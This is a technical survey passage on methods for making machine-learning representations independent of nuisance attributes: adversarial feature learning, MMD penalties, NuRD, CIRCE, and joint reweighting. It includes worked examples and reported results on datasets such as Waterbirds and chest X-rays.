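One way to measure dependence is to train another network to detect it. In *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017) train three networks together. An encoder computes the representation, from which a predictor estimates the label and an adversary estimates the nuisance attribute. Training updates the encoder to make the predictor more accurate and the adversary less accurate.

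Their adversary sees only the representation, so it enforces marginal independence. To enforce separation, the adversary must also receive the label. The objective is then

min over r and q, max over a, of E[−log q(y | r(x)) + λ log a(z | r(x), y)]

where q is the predictor, a is the adversary and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute r(x) for the batch, the predictor's probability for each label and the adversary's probability for each nuisance.
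2. Adjust the adversary to give the true nuisances a higher probability.
3. Adjust the encoder and predictor to give the true labels a higher probability, and the encoder also to lower the adversary's probability for the true nuisances.

One can alternate between the last two parts or do both at once, as Xie and colleagues do with a gradient reversal layer. This layer flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder.

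If the adversary is optimal at every step, the objective reduces to H(Y | r) − λ H(Z | r, Y), where H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about a variable. H(Z | r, Y) is at most H(Z | Y), which is fixed by the data, and the two are equal only if r contains no information about Z beyond what Y provides. The penalty is therefore smallest exactly when separation holds. If the adversary is not given the label, the second term becomes −λ H(Z | r), which rewards marginal independence between r and Z.

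The difference is visible in the binary example, where the core feature C equals the label 75% of the time and the nuisance Z equals it 90% of the time. The entropies, in natural logarithms, are:

| Representation | H(Y \| r) | H(Z \| r) | H(Z \| r, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.562 | 0.611 | 0.325 |
| (C, Z) | 0.277 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary given only C predicts Z correctly 70% of the time, because C is informative about the label and the label is informative about Z. The penalty therefore makes C score worse. A constant representation scores better than C when λ is above about 1.6, and (C, Z) scores better than C when λ is below about 0.47. If the adversary is also given the label, C gives it no further information about Z. C then scores better than a constant for every λ, and better than (C, Z) when λ is above about 0.88.

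Xie and colleagues describe the same conflict in general terms. Predicting the label and hiding the nuisance are compatible goals if the label and nuisance are independent, but if they are correlated, the goals conflict and λ determines the compromise. Identity and lighting in photographs of faces may be an example of the independent case. Much of the conflict arises because the adversary isn't given the label.

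They tested their method on three fairness datasets, among other tasks. It predicted credit ratings with 74.4% accuracy, compared with 72.7% and 72.3% for two earlier methods. On a census dataset, its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 81.3% and 82.3%. On the third dataset, where 85% of cases have the same label, every method was barely more accurate than always predicting that label. Their encoder also takes Z as an input so that it can learn, for example, to brighten a picture taken in poor light. It therefore needs Z at test time, unlike r(X).

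To check for remaining information, they trained a logistic regression to predict Z from the finished representation, and it did about as well as always guessing the most common value. This check is fairly weak because logistic regression finds only linear patterns. The adversary is similarly limited to the dependence it has learned to detect. If it is too small or undertrained, the penalty can be low even though r(X) still reveals the nuisance. An adversary that sees the label can also use the label alone to predict Z, so its accuracy should be compared with that baseline. In the binary example the baseline is 90%, so an adversary that recovers Z 90% of the time may have learned nothing from the representation.

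### Comparing distributions with MMD

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions needs no adversary, because with a suitable kernel one can compute it directly from a sample. A kernel k measures how similar two representations are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel

k(r, r′) = exp(−‖r − r′‖² / 2σ²)

which equals 1 when r and r′ are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. For a binary nuisance, the squared MMD is

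MMD² = mean k within z = 0 + mean k within z = 1 − 2 × mean k between the two

If the representations of pictures on grass resemble each other more than they resemble those of pictures on snow, the MMD is positive.

The width σ determines how far apart two values of r must be to count as dissimilar. Suppose r is 0 for every picture on grass and 1 for every picture on snow. With σ = 1, the similarity between the groups is 0.61 and MMD² is 0.79. With σ = 10, the similarity is 0.995 and MMD² is only 0.01, although r still determines the background. If σ is very small, almost all pairs of pictures count as dissimilar, and two samples from the same distribution can look different.

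To enforce separation, one computes the MMD within each label and adds up the results:

average loss + λ Σ_y MMD²(r given y and z = 0, r given y and z = 1)

Veitch and colleagues used a penalty of this kind in their experiments on reviews. The penalty needs enough examples of every combination of label and nuisance in each batch. Makar and colleagues found that it did worse than their own method, and conjectured that splitting the batch by label makes its estimates unstable.

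Their method first reweights the data to imitate p⊥ and then penalizes marginal dependence. Each example has the weight

u(y, z) = p(y) p(z) / p(y, z)

and training minimizes

Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ(h(r(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ MMD²ᵤ(r given z = 0, r given z = 1)

where h is the classifier on top of the representation and the subscript u means that the averages in the MMD are weighted as well. Under p⊥, the core feature is independent of the nuisance, so the penalty no longer counts against it. The same penalty without weights would reduce accuracy, as it does in the binary example.

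This avoids splitting the batch by label, but rare combinations remain just as important. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land has a weight of 14.7, and each landbird on land has a weight of 0.78. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.6% of the images with a land background but 23% of their total weight. An estimate of p⊥ from a single batch is therefore poor when the batch contains none of these images, and depends heavily on them when it contains two.

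The penalty is also weaker than separation. It allows the representation that encodes only whether the animal matches its background, so the method relies on the label loss to avoid such representations.

Suppose the model is linear, with r(x) = w·x, and let Δ be the difference between the average inputs for the two nuisance values under p⊥. If the penalty keeps the MMD at or below τ, the component of w along Δ is at most τ/‖Δ‖. So the more the background changes the average picture, the less the model can use the direction of that change.

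Ruling out that direction can also reduce the amount of data needed. Makar and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity of the model class, which measures how well its models can fit random labels. Let A be the maximum length of w, and let B₁ and B₂ be the largest sizes of the input along Δ and in the remaining directions. If only the length of w is limited, the bound for n examples from p⊥ is A√(B₁² + B₂²)/√n. Adding the MMD penalty changes it to (A B₂ + τB₁/‖Δ‖)/√n. If A = 1, B₁ = 4, B₂ = 3 and τ = 0, the bound falls from 5/√n to 3/√n. Reaching the same bound without the penalty would take 2.8 times as many examples. These are upper bounds, so the actual reduction in data may differ.

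Choosing λ and σ by accuracy alone could favour a model that uses the nuisance. The network can also overfit the penalty, so that the MMD is low on the training data but higher on new data. Makar and colleagues therefore first compute the weighted MMD on each of several held-out parts of the data and discard every model whose MMD differs significantly from zero in a t-test (p < 0.05). They then choose the best-performing model from those that remain. However, a model may pass the test only because the held-out parts are small and the MMD estimate is too noisy to be significant.

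The method as tested needs a binary label and a binary nuisance. For a nuisance with m values, Makar and colleagues suggest comparing every pair of values, which takes m(m − 1)/2 MMD terms (45 for ten hospitals, 4,950 for a hundred). They also suggest the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a related kernel measure that handles many values at once.

### Nuisance-randomized distillation

Puli and colleagues wanted a method that could handle a nuisance that is itself an image, such as the border of a photograph. Almost every border is unique, so examples can't be grouped by border and compared. Their method, nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD), first builds an approximation to p⊥ and then learns a representation from it.

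The usual version reweights the training examples by p(y)/p(y | z). This equals the weight Makar and colleagues use, but one can estimate it by training a classifier to predict the label from the nuisance alone. If cows and penguins are equally common and the classifier gives cows a probability of 90% when the border shows grass, a cow with that border has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a penguin with it has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5.

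A flexible classifier may memorize its training examples and give every true label a probability of 1. The weights would then equal p(y), so if the labels were equally common, every example would get the same weight and the correlation would not change. NuRD avoids this by cross-fitting, which splits the data into five parts and computes the weights for each part with a classifier trained on the other four. Overconfidence can still distort the weights. If the true probability of a penguin is 10% and the classifier gives 2%, the weight becomes 25 instead of 5. Puli and colleagues therefore recommend taking care that the probabilities are well calibrated.

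The other version trains a generative model of p(x | y, z). To build a new dataset, it repeatedly draws a label and a nuisance independently from the training data and generates a matching image. This can produce many examples of rare combinations, but the generator limits their quality.

The second step, distillation, looks for the uncorrelating representation that is most informative about the label. The direct objective is to maximize

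E⊥[log q(y | r(x))] − λ I⊥(Y; Z | r(X))

where I⊥(Y; Z | r(X)) is the conditional mutual information under p⊥, which is zero exactly when r is uncorrelating. The difficulty is that training can get stuck at a representation that contains only the nuisance and noise. Such a representation is uncorrelating, so it has no penalty, but it doesn't predict the label.

Appendix A.6 of the paper demonstrates this with the Gaussian example, where x₁ + x₂ cancels the nuisance and x₂ − x₁ cancels the label. Suppose training has reached r = x₂ − x₁, and the weights then change so that r also contains a small multiple s of the label. The formulas give an increase of about 0.06s² in the information about the label and about 0.19s² in the conditional mutual information. If λ is above 1/3, the change lowers the objective, so training returns to x₂ − x₁. Puli and colleagues plot the objective for λ = 20 and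 find a local maximum at x₂ − x₁ and the global maximum at x₁ + x₂.

One could start with a small λ and raise it gradually, but that requires choosing a schedule. NuRD instead penalizes every dependence between the nuisance and the pair of label and representation:

maximize E⊥[log q(y | r(x))] − λ I⊥((Y, r(X)); Z)

This enforces joint independence, which is equivalent to separation under p⊥. The penalty on the representation x₂ − x₁ is now λ · ½ log 4, or about 0.69λ. If the weight on x₁ stays at −1 and the weight on x₂ falls gradually from 1 to −1, the representation becomes −(x₁ + x₂). Along this path, the information about the label rises throughout and the penalty falls to zero, so training no longer gets stuck at x₂ − x₁. As in the lighting example, however, requiring joint independence rules out some useful uncorrelating representations.

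The mutual information comes from a further network, the critic, which works as follows:

1. Take the triples (y, r(x), z) from a batch.
2. Make a second set by replacing each z with the nuisance of a randomly chosen training example.
3. Train the critic to distinguish the original triples from the altered ones, using the same weights as for p⊥.
4. Average log[c/(1 − c)] over the original triples, where c is the critic's probability that a triple is original.

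If the nuisance is independent of the label and representation, the two sets have the same distribution, c is 0.5 and the average is zero. If the critic gives the original triples a probability of 0.75, the average is log 3, or about 1.1. Like an adversary, the critic can miss dependence it has not learned to detect. Puli and colleagues give it between 14 and 20 training steps for every step of the main network, and in the bird and X-ray experiments they restart it from scratch each time to prevent overfitting.

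### How NuRD performed

Each of their four experiments reverses the correlation between the nuisance and the label at test time, and the two labels are about equally common, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The first uses Gaussian data with a binary label. The second uses coloured images of the digits 0 and 1. In training, the colour matches the label 90% of the time and the digit matches it 75% of the time. The third uses 3,510 images from a version of Waterbirds in which 90% of the birds match their background. The last mixes chest X-rays from two collections, with 90% of the pneumonia cases from one and 90% of the healthy cases from the other.

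NuRD used the brightest pixel as the nuisance for the digits. For the birds it used a 14-pixel border around the edge of a 224-pixel image, and for the X-rays a 4-pixel border around the edge of a 32-pixel image. The table gives average accuracy over 10 runs on test data with the correlation reversed. Accuracy on held-out data like the training set is in brackets.

| Task | ERM | NuRD with weights | NuRD with a generator | Reference |
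|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian data | 39% (84%) | 58% (71%) | 58% (71%) | 62%, best linear uncorrelating representation |
| Coloured digits | 10% (90%) | 75% (75%) | 68% (73%) | 75%, best possible without colour |
| Waterbirds | 66% (91%) | 83% (85%) | not reported | 90%, trained on balanced data |
| Chest X-rays | 37% (89%) | 61% (75%) | 41% (70%) | none |

On the digits, NuRD with weights reached the best accuracy possible without colour. On the X-rays, its accuracy still fell by 14 percentage points when the correlation reversed, so the model still relied partly on the nuisance. This is unsurprising because a scanner can affect the whole image, and the border may reveal only part of that effect. Puli and colleagues say that neither NuRD nor ERM is accurate enough on this task for clinical use.

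The generator worked much worse on real images. On the X-rays, the classifier reached 90% on held-out generated images but 41% on real test images. For Waterbirds, classifiers trained on generated images did no better than chance on real ones, so Puli and colleagues left those classifiers out of the results. They suggest the training set may have been too small for the generator.

Removing the border before ordinary training (ERM) did not help. The scores, 65% on Waterbirds and 39% on the X-rays, were about the same as with the border. The centre of a picture also shows the background, so the nuisance remains. NuRD uses the border for information about the rest of the background. The exact size of the border mattered little in Waterbirds, where NuRD scored 81% with a border twice as wide.

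The strength of the penalty mattered more. All the main results use λ = 1. With λ = 5, a few runs on Waterbirds and the Gaussian data produced models with close to 50% accuracy, a large remaining dependence on the nuisance, or both. Without the runs that had a large validation loss, average test accuracy was 76% on Waterbirds and 61% on the Gaussian data. Puli and colleagues advise using the largest λ that keeps training stable across runs and the validation loss clearly below that of a model that ignores the input.

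The NuRD paper reports no run with the weights but without the penalty, even in the additional experiments in appendix B. The experiments therefore don't separate the effects of the two, and some or most of the gains over ERM may come from the weights. The closest thing to a control is a run on Waterbirds data with no correlation to correct, where NuRD used a constant as the nuisance. NuRD scored 88% and ERM scored 89%. But a constant nuisance makes the weights equal and the ideal penalty zero, so the run shows only that the rest of the procedure does little harm.

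### One regression in advance for continuous labels

NuRD can handle a complicated nuisance, but its experiments all use a binary label. Pogodin and colleagues developed a penalty for when both the label and the nuisance are numbers or short lists of numbers. An example is estimating a camera's direction from a photograph of a face, with the light's direction as the nuisance.

Conditional Independence Regression Covariance (CIRCE) conditions only the nuisance Z, not the representation, on the label Y. The relation between Y and Z doesn't change during training, so one can estimate it beforehand, from more data than a single batch contains.

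The method rests on a theorem that Daudin published in 1980. The representation satisfies separation exactly when

E[g(r(X)) (h(Z, Y) − E[h(Z, Y) | Y])] = 0

for all functions g and h with finite variance. The bracket is a residual, the part of h(Z, Y) that one could not predict from the label. If separation holds, then among cases with the same label, g(r(X)) is independent of the residual, whose average is zero. Their product therefore averages to zero too.

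In the binary example, the average of Z is 0.9 when Y = 1 and 0.1 when Y = 0. If h(Z, Y) = Z, the residual is Z minus the average for the given Y. For r = C, the average product of r and the residual is zero, as it should be. For r = Z, it is 0.09, which shows that r depends on Z given Y.

The function h must be able to depend on the label as well. Let r equal 1 when C and Z agree and 0 otherwise. This representation violates separation, but the average product with the same residual is 0.045 among cases with Y = 1 and −0.045 among cases with Y = 0, so the two cancel. With h(Z, Y) = ZY, only the cases with Y = 1 contribute, and the average over all cases is 0.0225. If every h is allowed, dependence cannot go undetected in this way.

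Nobody can check every function separately, but kernels make it possible to check a very large set at once. With suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian one, CIRCE is zero if and only if separation holds. For a batch of B examples, the estimate is

CIRCE = Tr[K_R (K_Y ⊙ K_Z)] / (B(B − 1))

where Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. K_R and K_Y contain the similarity between the representations and between the labels of each pair of examples. K_Z contains the inner product of their nuisance residuals. Written out, the trace is

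Σᵢ Σⱼ k(rᵢ, rⱼ) k(yᵢ, yⱼ) ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩

where eᵢ is the residual of example i. A pair adds to the penalty when the two examples have similar representations, similar labels and nuisances that deviate from what their labels predict in the same way. For instance, two faces photographed from about the same direction, both with the light further to the left than usual for that direction, should not have representations that are more alike because of it.

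The whole procedure is:

1. Set aside M examples and use them to predict the kernel features of Z from Y by ridge regression, which keeps the fitted function simple by penalizing large coefficients.
2. Choose the settings of the regression by leave-one-out validation. A formula gives the result without refitting the regression M times.
3. For each batch, use the stored regression to compute the residuals, and compute the similarities between the current representations.
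4. Minimize the usual loss plus λ times CIRCE.

The M examples can also serve as training data. When Pogodin and colleagues used them for both purposes in one experiment, the results hardly changed.

The error of the estimate shrinks at the rate

1/√B + 1/M^((β − 1)/(2(β + p)))

where β, which lies between 1 and 2, is larger when the relation between Y and Z is smoother, and p, between 0 and 1, is smaller when the kernel on Y is smoother. In the best case, with β = 2 and p close to zero, the second term is 1/M^(1/4). Halving the part of the error that comes from the batch then takes 4 times as many examples per batch, and halving the part that comes from the regression takes 16 times as many examples set aside. Doing the regression in advance is useful because M can be much larger than B.

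The rate assumes that the kernel regression can represent the true relation between Y and Z. This assumption excludes cases such as the one where distant decimal places of the label encode the nuisance, which is why CIRCE can have a guarantee despite the result of Shah and Peters. If the assumption is wrong, the residuals still contain information about the label, and the penalty may discourage useful features.

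### How CIRCE performed

Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with two other penalties. The Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC), which Quinzan and colleagues used, needs three regressions. Two of them involve the representation, so they must be repeated for every batch. The generalized covariance measure (GCM), from Shah and Peters, predicts both the representation and the nuisance from Y and measures the correlation between the two residuals. It needs one new regression per batch and can miss nonlinear dependence.

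The first experiment used simulated data, with 8,000 examples for training and 2,000 for evaluation. The network had to predict a fourth variable from Y, Z and a variable that depends on both, while keeping its predictions independent of Z given Y. Y is therefore an input here, not the label. The table gives the mean squared error and how much the predictions varied when Z changed and everything that does not depend on Z stayed the same.

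| Penalty | Error, case 1 | Variation, case 1 | Error, case 2 | Variation, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | 0.180 | 0.027 | 0.258 |
| GCM | 0.198 | below 0.00001 | 1.169 | below 0.00001 |
| HSCIC | 0.197 | below 0.00001 | 1.168 | below 0.00001 |
| CIRCE | 0.197 | below 0.00001 | 1.168 | below 0.00001 |

All three penalties removed the dependence on Z, and all three reduced accuracy by the same large amount. Accuracy fell so much because the target was mainly five times Z, plus some smaller terms. In the second case, the error even exceeds 1, the error that always predicting the average would give if the target had unit variance like the rest of the data. These cases show that CIRCE can enforce the condition, but they give no reason to prefer it.

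The methods performed differently when the variables had up to 20 dimensions. When the nuisance had many dimensions, CIRCE and HSCIC had similar trade-offs between accuracy and invariance, while GCM lost more accuracy for the same invariance. As the number of dimensions of Y grew, HSCIC became less effective, and it failed completely at 20. GCM still worked, but lost more accuracy than CIRCE.

The next test used about 590,000 simple images of a shape on a plain background. The label was the shape's vertical position, and the nuisance was related to its horizontal position. Pogodin and colleagues added noise to the vertical position in the image, so that in training the horizontal position predicted the label more precisely. They then tested on images with no link between the two positions. When the relation between the positions was linear, CIRCE did about as well as GCM with a strong penalty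 and better than HSCIC.

They also designed a relation that GCM cannot detect. The nuisance Z was symmetric noise around zero, and the horizontal position was Y + αZ² for a small α. A network that uses the horizontal position depends on Z, but Z² is uncorrelated with Z because positive and negative values cancel, so GCM does not penalize this dependence. CIRCE compares more general features of Z and had the lowest loss on the new images, followed by HSCIC. GCM did poorly, although it improved slightly as the penalty grew.

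The network had to estimate the camera's position from photographs of 28 people's faces while ignoring the direction of the light. Training used 11,405 images, and the regression used 1,267. CIRCE did slightly better than HSCIC when each was at its best setting, and GCM was numerically unstable. The evidence that CIRCE outperforms HSCIC is therefore strongest when Y has many dimensions, and modest on natural images. In all the image experiments, Pogodin and colleagues created the correlation by choosing which images to include or how to draw them.

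In DISCO, Kavak and colleagues enforce separation with a different measure, conditional distance correlation. It compares the distances between cases' predictions with the distances between their nuisance values, giving more weight to cases with similar labels.

### Which labels and nuisances each method can handle

The choice of method depends largely on the type of data:

| Method | Condition it enforces | Label | Nuisance |
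|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary that sees the label | Separation | Any type that the adversary can take as input | Categories in the experiments of Xie and colleagues; other types in principle |
| MMD within each label | Separation | A few categories | A few categories |
| Weighted MMD | Marginal independence under p⊥ | Two categories as tested | Two categories as tested; more with extra terms |
| NuRD | Joint independence under p⊥ | Two categories as tested | Any type, including an image |
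| CIRCE | Separation | One or more numbers | One or more numbers |

When the label and the nuisance each take two values, all five methods are possible, and the MMD penalties are the simplest because they need no additional network. The hardest case is a continuous label with an image as the nuisance. NuRD's theory allows it, but the weights p(y)/p(y | z) would require estimating the label's full probability density from each image, and Puli and colleagues tested only binary labels. CIRCE can handle a continuous label, but Pogodin and colleagues designed it for nuisances with relatively few dimensions.

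## Reweighting and resampling: when balanced data is enough

NuRD and the weighted MMD penalty both start by balancing the data, which may account for much of their success. Balancing is also much simpler than a penalty, since it needs no adversary, kernel or critic. *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, which covers nineteen methods for text whose source predicts the label, concludes that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remains a strong baseline. Schrouff and colleagues worked out when balancing is enough by itself and when it fails or does harm.

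### Where the weights come from

Let L(y, z) be a model's average loss among cases with label y and nuisance z. If each such case has weight u(y, z), the average loss on the training data is

Σ p(y, z) u(y, z) L(y, z)

Under p⊥, the same model has the average loss

Σ p(y) p(z) L(y, z)

The group losses are the same in both sums because p(x | y, z) is the same. The sums agree for every possible model only if p(y, z) u(y, z) = p(y) p(z), which gives

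u(y, z) = p(y) p(z) / p(y, z)

In the binary example, Z equals Y in 90% of the 400 cases. Each matching combination has probability 0.45 and each mismatched one 0.05, while p(y)p(z) is always 0.25. The weights are therefore 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 for matches and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for mismatches. Multiplying the 400 cases by these weights gives:

| Core feature (C) | Nuisance (Z) | Weighted cases with Y = 1 | Weighted cases with Y = 0 | Share with Y = 1 | Share before weighting |
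|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75 | 25 | 75% | 96.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 75 | 25 | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 75 | 25% | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 75 | 25% | 3.6% |

After weighting, the share depends only on C. A classifier that sees both features has no reason to use Z.

Instead of reweighting the loss, one can resample the dataset. Subsampling discards cases from the common groups, which here would leave 20 cases in each of the four groups, or 80 in total. Upsampling repeats cases from the rare groups, so each of the 40 mismatched cases would appear nine times, bringing the whole dataset to 720 cases. With unlimited data and an ideal learner, all three methods lead to the same classifier.

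Many papers, including *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), instead weight each example by 1/p(y, z), which gives every group the same total weight. This also makes label and nuisance independent, but it changes how common each label is. In Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds would rise from 23% to 50%, and the model would overestimate the probability of a waterbird wherever the true share is still 23%. Subsampling to equal groups keeps 224 of the 4,795 images, while subsampling in proportion to p(y)p(z), which preserves the frequency of each bird type and background, keeps about 325.

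### Balancing only the labels or only the nuisance

Class balancing makes all labels equally common, and group balancing (in this narrower sense) makes all nuisance values equally common. Neither removes the dependence between the label and the nuisance. In the 400 cases, both labels and both nuisance values are already equally common, so neither method would change anything, and Z would still equal Y 90% of the time.

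Balancing one variable can unbalance the other. Schrouff and colleagues give an example equivalent to 1,000 photographs of 250 cows, all on grass, and 750 penguins, a third of them on grass, so that half of the photographs show grass. Weighting the cows up to half the data raises the share with grass to ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓, or two thirds. For binary variables, the nuisance's share changes by the change in the label's frequency (here 0.25) times the difference in how often the nuisance occurs with each label (here ⅔).

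### When joint balancing is sufficient

Schrouff and colleagues divide the input into three parts. The first is causally connected to the label but not to the nuisance, like the outline of an animal. The second is connected only to the nuisance, like the background. The third consists of entangled features, which are connected to both. Here C denotes the first part, by analogy with the core feature, and R denotes the other two together.

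Their Proposition 4.2 gives two conditions under which the best predictor on balanced data is risk invariant:

- C satisfies separation under p⊥, so C ⟂ Z | Y.
- C is a sufficient statistic under p⊥, so the best prediction from the whole input uses only C.

The reasoning is the same as for Makar and D'Amour's best risk-invariant predictor. The predictor depends only on C, and C and Y have the same joint distribution in every member of the nuisance-varying family.

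Corollary 4.3 replaces these with conditions on the original training data. They are C ⟂ Z | Y and R ⟂ (Y, C) | Z, which means that once the nuisance is known, the rest of the input has nothing to do with the label or the core part. Under these conditions

p⊥(r, c | y) = p(c | y) Σ_z p(z) p(r | z)

The sum doesn't contain y, so R gives no further information about the label once C is known. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Checking them directly requires knowing which part of the input is which. That is more realistic for a table of named variables than for pixels.

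No other risk-invariant predictor does better than this one on any member of the family. Schrouff and colleagues also say that it is optimal on every member, which is too strong, because a predictor that also uses the nuisance can do better on the training distribution, as in the binary example. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for models trained with ERM, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss on data like the training set.

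### Four causal graphs

Schrouff and colleagues tested joint balancing on four tasks with different causal graphs. In three of them, the network has to classify images of handwritten digits as below 5 or not.

In the plain anticausal task, coloured noise covers the top of each image. The noise is red in 95% of images with one label and 10% of images with the other. This task meets the conditions of Corollary 4.3.

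The second task adds a green cross on the left or right of the image. Its position is also correlated with the label, but the balancing accounts only for the colour. The cross belongs to R, and it is related to the label even when the colour is known, so the corollary doesn't apply.

In the third task, the colour is an entangled feature. The noise is blue if Y = 1 or Z = 1, and red otherwise.

The fourth is the causal task of predicting whether readers found an Amazon review helpful. An unobserved common cause affects both the votes and the nuisance, which consists of artificial endings added to words such as "the". C ⟂ Z | Y does not hold in this task.

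The table gives each model's accuracy on new data distributed like its training set and on data where the label and nuisance are independent. For the task with the cross, the cross's position is also independent of the label in the second kind of data.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy on decoupled data | Worst-group accuracy on decoupled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
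| Digits, plain | Correlated | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| Digits, plain | Jointly balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Digits, second confounder | Jointly balanced | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 |
| Digits, entangled colour | Jointly balanced | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 |
| Reviews | Class-balanced | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 |
| Reviews | Jointly balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 |

In the plain task, balancing worked as the theory predicts. A linear classifier could recover the colour from the network's last hidden layer 99.6% of the time after training on correlated data, but 48.6% of the time after training on balanced data, which is no better than guessing.

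With the cross, the network did worse on decoupled data because it had learned to use the position. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the network seems not to have learned the task well. Its accuracy was 0.769, although the cross alone predicts the label about 85% of the time in the training data.

The zero for the entangled colour occurs because every red training image has Y = 0, whereas colour in the test images depends only on Z. Half of the test images with Y = 1 are therefore red, and the network gets practically all of them wrong. But this test changes how a given label and nuisance produce an image, which the nuisance-varying family holds fixed, so the result exaggerates how badly balancing fails within the family.

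Balancing can fail within the family too, as it did in the Gaussian example. Suppose colour is the only input, and a classifier trained on balanced data gives Y = 1 a probability of ⅔ for blue images and 0 for red ones. As Schrouff and colleagues point out, its average prediction is ⅔ when Z = 1 and ⅓ when Z = 0, although the label and nuisance are independent. In a member of the family where Z = 1 whenever Y = 0, every image is blue, so the classifier always gives Y = 1 a probability of ⅔. Its average log-likelihood is ½ log ⅔ + ½ log ⅓ = −0.75, which is worse than the −0.69 from always predicting 50%.

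In the review task, joint balancing reduced accuracy on data like the training set from 0.658 to 0.574, which Schrouff and colleagues regard as a large loss. However, part of the class-balanced model's 0.658 came from using the artificial endings, and the jointly balanced model did slightly better on decoupled data. Their comparison of models trained with a penalty is stronger evidence that balancing is harmful here.

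### Why balancing does not delete an arrow

In an anticausal task of the kind that the nuisance-varying family describes, balancing is equivalent to removing the cause that links the nuisance to the label, such as a common cause, while leaving everything else the same. The balanced distribution, p(x | y, z) p(y) p(z), is what the causal graph would produce if the label and nuisance had no connection.

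Schrouff and colleagues state in Proposition 5.1 that this is not true in general. The 400 imaginary reviews from the discussion of counterfactual invariance show why. All the book reviews are positive, and readers found 90 of the 100 well-written ones and 50 of the 100 badly written ones helpful. All the clothing reviews are negative, and readers found 50 of the 100 well-written ones and 10 of the 100 badly written ones helpful.

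Sentiment and votes agree in 280 of the 400 cases (140 helpful positive reviews and 140 unhelpful negative ones). Joint balancing gives these a weight of 0.71 and the other 120 a weight of 1.67. Among the positive reviews, the well-written ones then have a total weight of 90 × 0.71 + 10 × 1.67 = 81 out of 200, or 40%. Among the negative reviews, their share is 60%.

If one had really deleted the link between product and votes, 50% of both kinds would still be well written. Balancing has instead created a link between writing quality and sentiment that did not exist before. Writing quality and sentiment were already related among reviews with the same votes. The weights depend on the votes, so they bring this relationship into the data as a whole. In general,

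p⊥(c | z) = Σ_y p(c | y, z) p(y)

which depends on z unless C ⟂ Z | Y (apart from coincidences).

Sentiment also still helps predict votes in the balanced data, so a model trained on that data would learn to use it. Among well-written reviews, the weighted share that readers found helpful is 79% for positive reviews and 70% for negative ones. Among badly written reviews, the shares are 30% and 21%.

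(The proof of Proposition 5.1 includes an anticausal example as well, but the graph with the deleted arrow still allows the dependence that it derives, so it is not a counterexample. The causal examples are enough to prove the proposition.)

### How balancing and a penalty can spoil each other

When the correlation in a causal task comes from a common cause, the appropriate penalty is the one for marginal independence. On the original 400 reviews, this penalty does not penalize the use of writing quality, because writing quality is unrelated to sentiment. On the balanced reviews it does, because 40% of the positive reviews and 60% of the negative ones are well written.

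Schrouff and colleagues found this effect on the Amazon reviews. When they trained on the original data, a medium or strong marginal penalty kept accuracy nearly constant as the correlation changed. On jointly balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy less constant. At similar penalty strengths, the models trained on balanced data were also less accurate across the test sets. For such tasks, they recommend using the penalty without balancing first.

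The opposite problem arises in an anticausal task, where a marginal penalty needs balanced data. Suppose each photograph has a core coordinate that averages +1 for cows and −1 for penguins, and a background coordinate that averages +1 for grass and −1 for snow. If 90% of the animals match their background, the core coordinate averages 0.8 on grass and −0.8 on snow. If a linear model ignores the background and gives the core coordinate a weight of w, its average output therefore differs by 1.6w between the two backgrounds.

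Proposition A6 of Makar and colleagues generalizes this. Without reweighting, a strict enough limit on the MMD excludes the best risk-invariant predictor, so the penalty creates a tradeoff between invariance and accuracy.

The penalty can also introduce a new dependence on the nuisance. The model in the example could make its average outputs equal on grass and snow by giving the background coordinate a weight of −0.8w. The average output for cows would then be 0.2w on grass and 1.8w on snow. The overall averages would satisfy the penalty, but the model would be treating grass as evidence against a cow.

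A separation penalty avoids both problems in anticausal tasks, because weights that depend only on y and z do not change p(r | y, z). The table lists which penalties leave the core part of the input alone:

| Task | Data | Separation penalty | Marginal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | Original | yes | no |
| Anticausal | Jointly balanced | yes | yes |
| Causal with a common cause | Original | no | yes |
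| Causal with a common cause | Jointly balanced | no | no |

A suitable penalty can make up for what balancing misses. On the digits with the entangled colour, Schrouff and colleagues added a separation penalty to the balanced data, and worst-group accuracy improved markedly at medium penalty strengths. With the green cross, the same penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance. They suggest that the network had learned to rely only on the cross. Balancing without a penalty did better there, but neither approach solved the problem.

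### What large weights cost

Everything so far assumes plenty of data. With a limited sample, an average that depends on a few heavily weighted cases is unreliable. A common rule of thumb is that an average over n weighted cases is about as precise as one over n/M unweighted cases, where the weights average 1 and M is the average squared weight.

The same quantity appears in Makar and colleagues' bound on how far the loss under p⊥ can exceed the weighted training loss. One term of the bound is proportional to √(M/n) and another to the largest weight divided by n.

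For a binary label and nuisance that are both evenly split and agree with probability a, M equals 1/(4a(1 − a)). This is what 10,000 cases are then worth:

| Agreement | Weight of a mismatched case | Worth after reweighting | Kept by subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 5 | 3,600 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 50 | 396 | 200 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 40 | 20 |

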